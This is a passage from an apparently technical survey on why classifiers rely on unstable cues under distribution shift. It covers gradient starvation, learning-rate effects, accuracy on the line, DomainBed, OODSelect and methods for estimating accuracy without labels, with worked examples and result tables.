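The last row shows that the infrared images contained enough information for about 83% accuracy, but the network trained on them directly scored seven points lower. (The margins of error for the stained and infrared accuracies overlap slightly, but those for the AUCs, 0.91 and 0.83, do not.) Averaging away all spatial detail lowered the infrared network's score on new patients by less than half a point, compared with more than 20 points for the stained-tissue network. The infrared network therefore relied mostly on the overall chemical spectrum rather than the shape of the tissue.

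Oh and colleagues attribute this to how well the spectrum alone predicts. Once it fits 83% of the training examples, learning shape can help with only a few more. The network fits some of those with patterns that do not carry over to new patients, which is why spatial detail adds five points in training and almost nothing in the test. In stained tissue, colour alone predicts poorly, so the network must learn shapes and textures to reach a low training error. An experiment with single infrared bands supports this explanation, because the more informative a band's average value was, the less its network responded to fine spatial detail.

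As a result, the infrared network missed more of the tumours that filled only a small part of an image. But its accuracy was well above chance, and the spectrum is a real sign of disease, so the study is evidence of simplicity bias, not of a reversed cue.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias influences which feature a network learns. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) explains why learning one feature can stop the network from learning another. With cross-entropy loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. If an easy cue lets the model classify an example with 99% confidence, that example has only a hundredth of the influence it would have if the model gave the right answer zero probability. The example then provides hardly any further gradient for learning the core feature.

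Suppose that, in the linear model from the previous examples, both features always predict the label correctly in training, but the core feature is 1 or −1 while the cue is 2 or −2. The same change in weight then changes the score more for the cue. With the exponential loss, gradient descent keeps the cue's weight at twice the core feature's weight throughout training. The cue's values are also twice as large, so it contributes four times as much to the score.

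| After training time 100 | Core feature alone | Core feature and cue |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight | 4.62 | 1.24 |
| Score for the right label in training | 4.62 | 6.22 |
| Score for the right label with the cue reversed | – | −3.73 |

The cue has cut the core weight by almost three quarters, although the core feature predicts just as well as before. After a reversal, every answer is wrong. Longer training would not help, because the four-to-one ratio never changes. In the four-point task, exceptions slowly reduced the cue's relative influence, but this task has none, so nothing in the training data penalises using the cue.

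### Underspecification and the learning rate

The accounts so far explain why training tends towards one solution rather than another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that a test on held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish between those solutions, as with the 100 BERT runs on MNLI. The solution an engineer gets depends on details of the training procedure, including the random seed.

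One such detail is the *learning rate*, the size of the steps that gradient descent takes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied it on several image datasets, in most cases training each network until it classified every training image correctly. The table covers three of these datasets:

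- Coloured digits, with ten classes and a typical colour for each. Unlike in Colored MNIST as Arjovsky and colleagues built it, the digit always gives the right label.
- Pairs of digits, in which the dimmer one on the left gives the label and the brighter one on the right is the cue.
- Digits joined to photographs, a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' images in which the photograph gives the label.

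The cue was wrong in 2.5% of the training images for the first two datasets and 10% for the last. In the test images, the cue was unrelated to the label, so a network that always followed it would score 10%. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried.

| Network | Coloured digits | Pairs of digits | Digits with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 26.2–47.5% |
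| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% | 23.3–34.4% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% | 24.9–33.5% |

In general, larger learning rates gave higher accuracy after the shift, up to the point where training became unstable. Held-out data from the training source would barely show the difference. If ResNet-18 correctly classifies every digit that has its typical colour, its accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% after the shift imply that it gets 65% and 91% of the exceptions right. Only 2.5% of the images at the source are exceptions, so its accuracy there would be 99.1% in one case and 99.8% in the other, a gap of less than one point compared with 23 points after the shift.

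Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the cue, so it classifies most images correctly but gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its scores grow quickly, and cross-entropy assigns a high loss to confident errors. Suppose the network scores the label indicated by the cue 2 points above the other label. The loss is 0.13 when the cue is right and 2.13 when it is wrong, so exceptions that make up 2.5% of the data account for 30% of the total loss. If all the scores are four times as large, the exceptions account for 99.8%. The next steps then depend almost entirely on the exceptions and weaken the network's reliance on the cue. With small steps, the network can keep relying on the cue and memorise the exceptions one by one.

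Consistent with this mechanism, test accuracy rose closely with the highest share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. But the learning rate could affect both in some other way, and it is not the only setting that matters. For ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% as the batch size (the number of examples per step) varied, and from 68.4% to 91.2% as the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) varied. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights raised the best accuracy to 94.3%.

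A high learning rate was not always enough, either. On CelebA, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, so even the best score was slightly below the 50% expected by chance with two classes. The proposed mechanism also requires some training examples in which the cue is wrong. In the original joined images, the digit was always right in training, so there were no confident mistakes for large steps to correct.

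### Does more data help?

According to most of these accounts, more data from the same source should help little. In the four-point task, the weights depend on the share of exceptions, so doubling the data does not change them. Geometric skew may also persist, because the ratio in the theorem depends only on the share of exceptions if the length of the weights grows as a fixed power of the number of examples. Changing the mix should help more. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the loss on greenish images was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish than when 0.1% were.

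Earlier evidence is consistent with this. More photographs from the same wildlife cameras barely helped at new cameras, while added counterexamples corrected BERT's errors on HANS. In the infrared study, Oh and colleagues dropped the hardest 5% of training examples and accuracy on new patients rose by 2.4 points, perhaps because the network had fitted those examples with patterns that did not generalise.

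Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give a theoretical reason why the range of the data matters. They compare the training distribution with an ideal one in which every combination of label and cue is equally common, and look for the most compact features that keep all the useful information about the label. If the right answer for each input is the same under both distributions, and the training data cover every input that can occur under the ideal one, these features are also the same, however rare some inputs are in training. If some inputs are missing, the features learned in training may include the cue or leave out part of the core feature. In the restaurant example, if every fork lay on a white plate and every spoon on a dark one, the plate would predict the label as well as the cutlery does.

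This result concerns the best possible features, not the ones a real training run finds. The four-point task includes every combination of label and cue, yet gradient descent still gives the cue some weight after any realistic amount of training. Covering every combination is necessary in general, but it may not be sufficient.

### Do larger models and longer training help?

The accounts differ on the size of the model. Simplicity bias suggests that a larger network may leave its extra capacity unused. Underspecification suggests that results should vary more, because a larger network can fit the training data in more ways. For the pairs of digits, moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 lowered the worst score from 85.4% to 42.0% but left the best score almost unchanged. An experiment that used only one small learning rate could have concluded that larger models rely more on unstable cues, and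 one that used only a large learning rate could have found no difference. On the digits with photographs, however, even the best score was 13 points lower for ResNet-50. (The range of learning rates differed between networks, so these comparisons are approximate.)

Larger language models did clearly better on HANS. They had learned a great deal about language before they were trained on MNLI, which may have made grammar an easier feature to use. If so, the result is compatible with simplicity bias, which depends on how simple a feature is for a given network. Pretraining does not always help, as the CelebA scores show.

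If statistical skew is the cause, longer training should help, but very slowly. If geometric skew is the cause, longer training should not cure the problem, because the maximum-margin classifier that training approaches uses the cue. Longer training should also change nothing under gradient starvation when the cue has no exceptions in the training data. When Barsbey and colleagues kept training ResNet-18 on the coloured digits after it had fitted every image, test accuracy hardly changed, whether the learning rate was low or high. In a separate experiment on ordinary photographs, they started with a high learning rate and later cut it to a hundredth. Almost all the benefit of the high rate was in place after the first 1,000 steps.

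Longer fine-tuning improved most models on HANS, probably because they had not yet fitted MNLI's few exceptions after one pass through the data. But once a network has fitted or memorised its exceptions, their gradients are small too, so there is little left for further training to correct.

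## How often better test accuracy means worse accuracy after a shift

If relying on unstable cues often raised accuracy at the training source and lowered it elsewhere, an engineer who chose the model with the best test score would often choose a poor one for other settings. Researchers look for this trade-off by training many models on the same data and comparing their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On most complete test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Critics reply that few of those test sets contain a shift that could produce the trade-off, and that it often appears in parts of the same test sets.

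### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well for many models and shifts. The tests included new versions of the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs from new places, and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlation held across network designs, training settings, dataset sizes and training lengths. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

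The relationship is close to a straight line once the accuracies are on a *probit* scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a model with 80% accuracy at the training source has 60% elsewhere, and one with 95% has 84%. A model can therefore lie on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy. The line's position can also depend on the training method. For the wildlife photographs, *Accuracy on the Line* reports one line for networks pretrained on ImageNet and another for networks trained from scratch.

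The line can rise even when the models use unstable cues. As in the first section, suppose a cue is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use, and each model combines it with a core feature.

| Invented model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue in 50% of cases, core feature right 60% of the time | 75% | 35% |
| Follows the cue in 50% of cases, core feature right 80% of the time | 85% | 45% |
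| Never follows the cue, core feature right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the cue in 30% of cases, core feature right 75% of the time | 79.5% | 55.5% |

Two of the models follow the cue half the time and differ only in how well they read the core feature. The one that reads it better is more accurate both on the test set and after the shift, although both are below chance after the shift. The other two models differ only in how much they use the cue. The one with the higher test accuracy does worse after the shift, but both stay above chance. Whether the line slopes up or down depends on what varies between the models, so its direction can't show whether any of them is below chance.

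### DomainBed: ERM against eight specialised methods

If unstable cues were a serious problem on common test sets, methods designed to resist them should beat ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, which the paper calls domains. The datasets include Colored MNIST, a set of Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs, and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

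Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group DRO. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden environment, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They also needed a rule for choosing among the 20 networks, and tried three:

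- The first uses held-out images from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-out* selection trains on all but one of the training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out, for each in turn.
- *Oracle* selection uses labelled images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

The table gives the average over all seven datasets and the result for one hidden environment, the Colored MNIST images with reversed colours.

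| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | Best specialised method, average | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 30.0% | 65.2% |

CORAL and MMD both push the network towards features that have similar distributions in every training environment. Neither they nor any other method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7%, compared with the published best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this is because they used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. These are ordinary ways to raise in-distribution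 accuracy, so the result fits accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate after a shift.

Later work has not overturned this conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed as evidence that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. It adds that performance still drops sharply under the natural shifts in WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets. ERM's success on DomainBed therefore means only that the alternatives are no better, and shifts can still reduce its accuracy. Some of the test environments may also be more familiar to the network than they seem. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretraining, which could give a network information about the test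 environment.

### The reversed colours and the choice of model

When the colours were reversed, accuracy depended more on how a network was selected than on how it was trained. With oracle selection, IRM did about as well as in the original paper, but with either of the other selection rules it did no better than predicting from colour alone.

Colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so a network that relies on colour scores higher on held-out training images. Even if one of the 20 IRM networks had relied on the digit, it would not have been selected by this score. Holding out one training environment for selection does not help, because colour predicts the label well in both environments. Choosing by accuracy on data from the training source is a form of ERM, and it can undo what a specialised method achieved in training.

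This failure barely affects the overall averages, because the reversed environment is one of three in one of seven datasets and so has a weight of 1/21. IRM's gain of 55 points there raises its overall average by only 2.6 points.

ERM did much better, scoring about 73%, when the training data included the reversed colours and one of the other environments was hidden. This was because colour predicted the label correctly in only 45–50% of the pooled training images, so the digit was the better guide. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) similarly reports that adding a second environment with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median, whereas adding another with the usual colours did not. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that the best ERM solution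 is also an invariant one if the training environments differ enough and an assumption about the causal structure of the data holds. This result offers no protection when all the training sources share the same misleading cue.

### Noisy labels can turn the line downwards

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites Teney and colleagues' finding that accuracy on the line holds in most datasets but not all. Teney and colleagues compared a more diverse set of models than earlier studies had, and found inverse correlations on some real datasets. This agrees with the invented models above, where the line slopes downwards only if the models differ in how much they use the cue. A comparison of similar models could miss such a trade-off.

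Sanyal and colleagues identified two conditions that together produce a falling line, where better test accuracy goes with worse accuracy after a shift: noisy labels that the network memorises, and many *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. To fit a mislabelled example, a network has to distinguish it from similar examples with the correct label. The core feature indicates the correct label, so the network uses nuisance features. This may do little harm on data from the training source, but a shift can change many nuisance features at once.

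Researchers tested how accuracy before a shift relates to accuracy after it, using Colored MNIST. They varied the label noise and trained small networks until every training label was fitted. The shifted test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label than the training images. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better after the shift when there was little label noise, but did worse when there was more.

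In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world predicted the label, then tested the networks on the usual images for new places and times.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Correlation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
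| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

The unstable cue alone was therefore not enough to make the line slope downwards. Networks that were smaller, were stopped early in training or had a stronger weight penalty did not memorise the noise, and their line still sloped upwards. A noise probability of one half is extreme, so this experiment shows that the effect can occur with real photographs, but not that it is common.

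For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. Consider an example that the classifier assigns to the positive class, and a random shift that changes only the nuisance features. The probability that the classifier's answer changes is at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\left(\tau\gamma - C/k\right)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

The classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, whose weights range in size from $\tau$ to $M$. The shift moves these features against their weights by $\gamma$ on average, with a spread of $\sigma$ in each feature. $C$ is the highest score of any example before the shift, and the bound requires $C \leq \tau\gamma k$.

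If all the nuisance weights are 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and $\sigma$ and $C$ are both 1, the bound is 22% for 50 nuisance features, 86% for 100 and 99.8% for 200. The weights are small, but their effects add up when the shift pushes them all in the same direction.

This also explains why more data can lower accuracy after a shift. At a constant noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the model needs more nuisance features to fit them. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with linear classifiers, more data always raised in-distribution accuracy, but when the labels were noisy it lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

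However, the theorem does not predict accuracy below chance on a balanced two-class test. A shift that lowers every score turns positive answers negative but doesn't change the negative ones, so if the classifier was accurate before the shift, its accuracy falls towards 50%. Accuracy would fall much lower only if the shift pushed the two classes' scores in opposite directions, as a reversed cue does.

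Methods that resist label noise in theory may not solve the problem in practice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* compares such methods on synthetic and real datasets with added label noise and finds no clear evidence that they generally do better.

### Can the usual benchmarks detect reliance on a cue?

The evidence for ERM comes from a particular set of benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the right answer for a given image. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that a single classifier can do well in every environment of the prevailing benchmarks. These benchmarks can still contain an unstable cue, as the forks and spoons show, but relying on it can hurt a model's score only if the cue becomes much less useful in the test.

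Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks fail this requirement. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test robustness to unstable cues but includes no shift that makes those cues harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on such cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main condition more simply: the cue must reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise.

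In an invented example, a core feature and an unstable cue each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 within each of two equally common classes. The class means differ by 1 on the core feature and by 2 on the cue. The best classifier for the training data gives the cue twice the weight of the core feature. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only the core feature.

| Difference between the classes on the cue in the test | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with the core feature only |
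|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 86.8% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.62 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 58.8% | 69.1% |
| −0.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| −2 (complete reversal) | 25.1% | 69.1% |

If the cue keeps half its strength, the classifier that relies on it loses 12 points of accuracy but still does better than the one that ignores it, so a benchmark with that shift would favour reliance on the cue. Ignoring the cue gives better accuracy only once the cue has lost more than two thirds of its strength, though it does not have to reverse. Accuracy falls below chance only when the cue reverses by more than 0.5, so a benchmark can be well specified even if every model stays above chance on it.

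Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest building new ones around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that they also found unstable cues in CivilComments, a collection of online comments, so the concern extends to text. It also reports that they advise against averaging results across datasets, because averages can hide important differences. DomainBed's average, for example, gives the reversed colours a weight of only 1/21.

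Some benchmark designers try to keep the relation between inputs and labels stable. *NICO++* (2023), for example, presents its low concept shift and high covariate shift as advantages. A test of whether a network recognises familiar animals in unfamiliar surroundings needs this stability. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls such changes in the inputs diversity shift and distinguishes them from changes in the correlation between cue and label. It notes that research concentrated on diversity shift until Colored MNIST drew attention to the other kind. ERM's good results on one kind of shift are weak evidence of how well it handles the other.

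The argument about misspecification has two limits. A rising line is good evidence of a misspecified benchmark only if the models vary enough in how much they use the cue. Two of the invented models at the start of this section lie on a rising line even though the cue has fully reversed. The argument also does not show how often harmful shifts happen in use. If researchers set aside every dataset with a rising line, the remaining ones will show the trade-off, but how many remain depends on the selection rule. The audit weakens the evidence that the trade-off is rare, but it does not prove that the trade-off is common.

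### Subsets on which better models do worse

A test set can also contain the trade-off without showing it in its total score. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find the part of a test set where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy. It has three steps:

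1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset of a fixed size $S$ that makes the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

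$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}, \text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

The second accuracy is a weighted average over the chosen examples. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to $S$.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues applied it to six datasets, using two hospitals from Camelyon17 as separate tests. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column is calculated from the counts.

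| Test data | Models | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from another image collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
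| Wildlife at a new camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included bobcats behind obstacles and in infrared pictures. Many of the excluded images showed bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame, as in the training data.

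Only the chest X-ray subset covers more than half of its test set. The shares also do not measure how many examples better models get wrong, because a subset can include many neutral examples and still have an overall correlation of −0.3 or lower if the rest have a strongly negative correlation.

### Would a search find such subsets anyway?

Searching through enough examples can produce a negative correlation by luck. Suppose that 1,000 models answered 2,000 questions by tossing coins. For about half of the questions, answering correctly would have a slightly negative correlation with the models' in-distribution accuracy, averaging about −0.025. Accuracy on those 1,000 questions combined would have a correlation of about −0.6 with in-distribution accuracy, as strong as the one for the chest X-rays. The correlation would disappear with new models, because their coin tosses would be different.

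Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used separate groups of models to choose the examples, tune the search and measure the final correlation, so luck with one group cannot explain a strong negative correlation in another. In a stricter version, the models used to choose the examples and those used to test them had different architectures. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

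They ran several other checks:

- Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set, so a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the line.
- The examples that models got wrong most often had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect finds more than generally difficult examples.
- Correlations based on ranks gave similar results, so a few unusual models do not explain the pattern.
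- Choosing the images least like the training images often gave positive correlations, so unfamiliar appearance is not a sufficient explanation either.
- Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random selections would.

The mix of patients also rules out the simplest version of the default-answer problem found on HANS, a bias towards one answer. Healthy patients made up 39% of the X-rays OODSelect selected and 38% of the full set. If the better models did worse only because they predicted "no finding" less often, OODSelect would have selected a larger share of healthy patients.

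Wrong test labels are harder to rule out. In a two-class test, a model that recognises the true class of a mislabelled example is marked wrong, so better models should score worse on such examples, and OODSelect would then collect labelling errors. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples counts against this explanation, as does a test of vision-language models not fine-tuned on these datasets. Among those models, higher accuracy on the original training source went with higher accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If labelling errors were the main cause, these models should have shown the negative pattern too. This evidence is limited because, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note, the models may have been trained on these public datasets.

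Part of the chest X-ray result could still arise because the new hospital labels X-rays differently. If so, models that learned the training hospitals' definition of a "finding" more accurately would do worse on patients whom the new hospital labels differently. The vision-language models' results do not rule this out, because those models had not specifically learned either definition.

The controls therefore rule out luck, but they do not show that an unstable cue caused each negative correlation. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in sex, race and medical devices, and more of them had a label for other pleural conditions (68% compared with 61%). These differences are clues, but they do not identify what the models used. For the other image datasets, automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were inconsistent. A further control would be to run the same search on new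 images from the training source. If it found equally large subsets there, the shift between sources could not be the main explanation. In the abstract of the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, which is appropriately more cautious than the "is often" in their preprint.

A reliable negative correlation may still involve only a modest loss of accuracy. The chest X-ray subset makes up 77% of the test images. Accuracy on the whole test rises as accuracy on the subset falls, so each point lost on the subset must come with a gain of at least 3.3 points on the other images. Even if accuracy on the other images rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the subset would fall by less than 15 points.

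Test accuracy and accuracy after a shift can be negatively correlated even when every model stays above chance, as on the Camelyon17 subsets. On the wildlife subset, some models scored near or below chance, which is 10% for ten classes.

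## Predicting, testing for and repairing the failure before deployment

OODSelect needs correct labels from the new source, but an engineer about to deploy a model often has thousands of new cases and no labels, because a radiologist or annotator would have to supply each one. Several methods estimate accuracy without labels for the new cases. They work well on many shifts, but they can all fail when a cue is reversed, so engineers also need tests that deliberately break the cue and ways to repair a model that fails.

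### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and lower probabilities tend to go with lower accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn this tendency into an estimate. On labelled held-out data from the training source, they choose a confidence threshold $t$ so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate at the new source:

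$$\Pr_{\text{train}}[s(X) < t] = R_{\text{train}}(f), \qquad \hat{R}_{\text{use}}(f) = \Pr_{\text{use}}[s(X) < t]$$

Here $s(X)$ measures the model's confidence on input $X$. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 held-out cases. The threshold is then just above the confidence of the 100 least confident cases. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. This estimate is correct if the model gets 250 of the new cases wrong, even if they are not the same 250.

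The estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural variants of ImageNet, 2.7 for satellite images and 7.1 for online comments. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the test images showed kinds of object missing from the training classes.

The method can even estimate the error rate correctly when the cue's reliability changes. The invented classifier from the discussion of geometric skew gives the core feature a weight of 1.6 and the cue a weight of 0.6. When the cue is wrong, the classifier's mistakes have scores up to 0.2 on the wrong side of the boundary. Half of these mistakes are within 0.1 of the boundary, and so are an equal number of right answers on the other side. A threshold of 0.1, which counts every example within 0.1 of the boundary as a mistake, therefore gives the right total however often the cue is wrong. If the cue reverses on every example, both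 the estimated and the true error rate are 7%. Garg and colleagues prove this for a family of similar tasks, in which the core feature always determines the label.

Colored MNIST is different because the right answer for a given image changes between training and test. The best model for the training data has a confidence of 94% when colour and digit agree and 65% when they conflict. Conflicts rise from 32.5% of images in training to 70% in the test, so average confidence falls. But if the same share of conflicting images exceeds the confidence threshold in both environments, the estimated accuracy is still 68%, while the true accuracy is 10%.

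### Why unlabelled data can hide a reversal

The estimate fails completely if the inputs do not change. Suppose each input is a plain red or green card, and a classifier answers "1" for red and "0" for green.

| New source | Colours of the cards | How often the colour is right | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half red, half green | 90% | 90% |
| B | Half red, half green | 10% | 10% |

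The unlabelled cards provide the same evidence in both cases, so any method that uses only them must give both sources the same estimate. That estimate is wrong by at least 40 points for one of the sources.

Garg and colleagues prove that the training distribution and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(Y \mid X)$. Covariate shift and label shift each satisfy this condition under standard assumptions, but the engineer has to know which one applies.

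For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have influenza, and 90% of those with influenza have a fever, as do 30% of the rest. A program that diagnoses influenza from fever alone is right 80% of the time. At another clinic, 84% of patients have a fever. If that is only because influenza is more common there, the program's accuracy is 88%. If instead fever is more common, but patients with a fever and patients without one are each as likely to have influenza as at the first clinic, its accuracy is 77%. Someone who knows only the fever rate can't tell which figure is correct.

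### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

We can measure how often two networks agree without knowing the correct answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured this for pairs of networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, using data from the training source (in-distribution) and new data (out-of-distribution). Wherever in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, the two rates of agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

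An engineer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert in-distribution accuracy into an estimate for the new source. Baek and colleagues improve the estimate by also using how much each pair agrees on the new data. With $z$ for the probit transform and $a$ for the slope of the line, they assume that

$$\frac{z(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) + z(\text{acc}'_{\text{out}})}{2} = z(\text{agr}_{\text{out}}) + a\left[\frac{z(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + z(\text{acc}'_{\text{in}})}{2} - z(\text{agr}_{\text{in}})\right]$$

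Only the two accuracies on the left are unknown. Three or more networks provide enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy. The networks can be snapshots from a single training run, although the estimates are then slightly worse.

| Test data | Fit of the agreement line ($R^2$) | Average error, agreement | Average error, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new images | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
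| ImageNetV2, new images | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |

The estimates were worst where the agreement rates did not lie on a line, so a poor fit is a warning. But this warning can be absent when a cue reverses. With the red and green cards, every pair of models agrees exactly as often at source B as in training. The points therefore lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

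### How well these methods rank models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models, which matters when an engineer has to choose one. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

The table shows the four methods that Yu and colleagues single out as the best overall. *Neighbourhood invariance* measures how often a model gives the same answer after a slight change to the image. *Optimal transport* compares the model's predictions on new data with the label frequencies in the training data. The first row gives the average of the published correlations, and the last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

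| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Optimal transport | Neighbourhood invariance | Successful methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all datasets | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | – |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 | 2 |
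| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | −0.19 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.79 | 1 |

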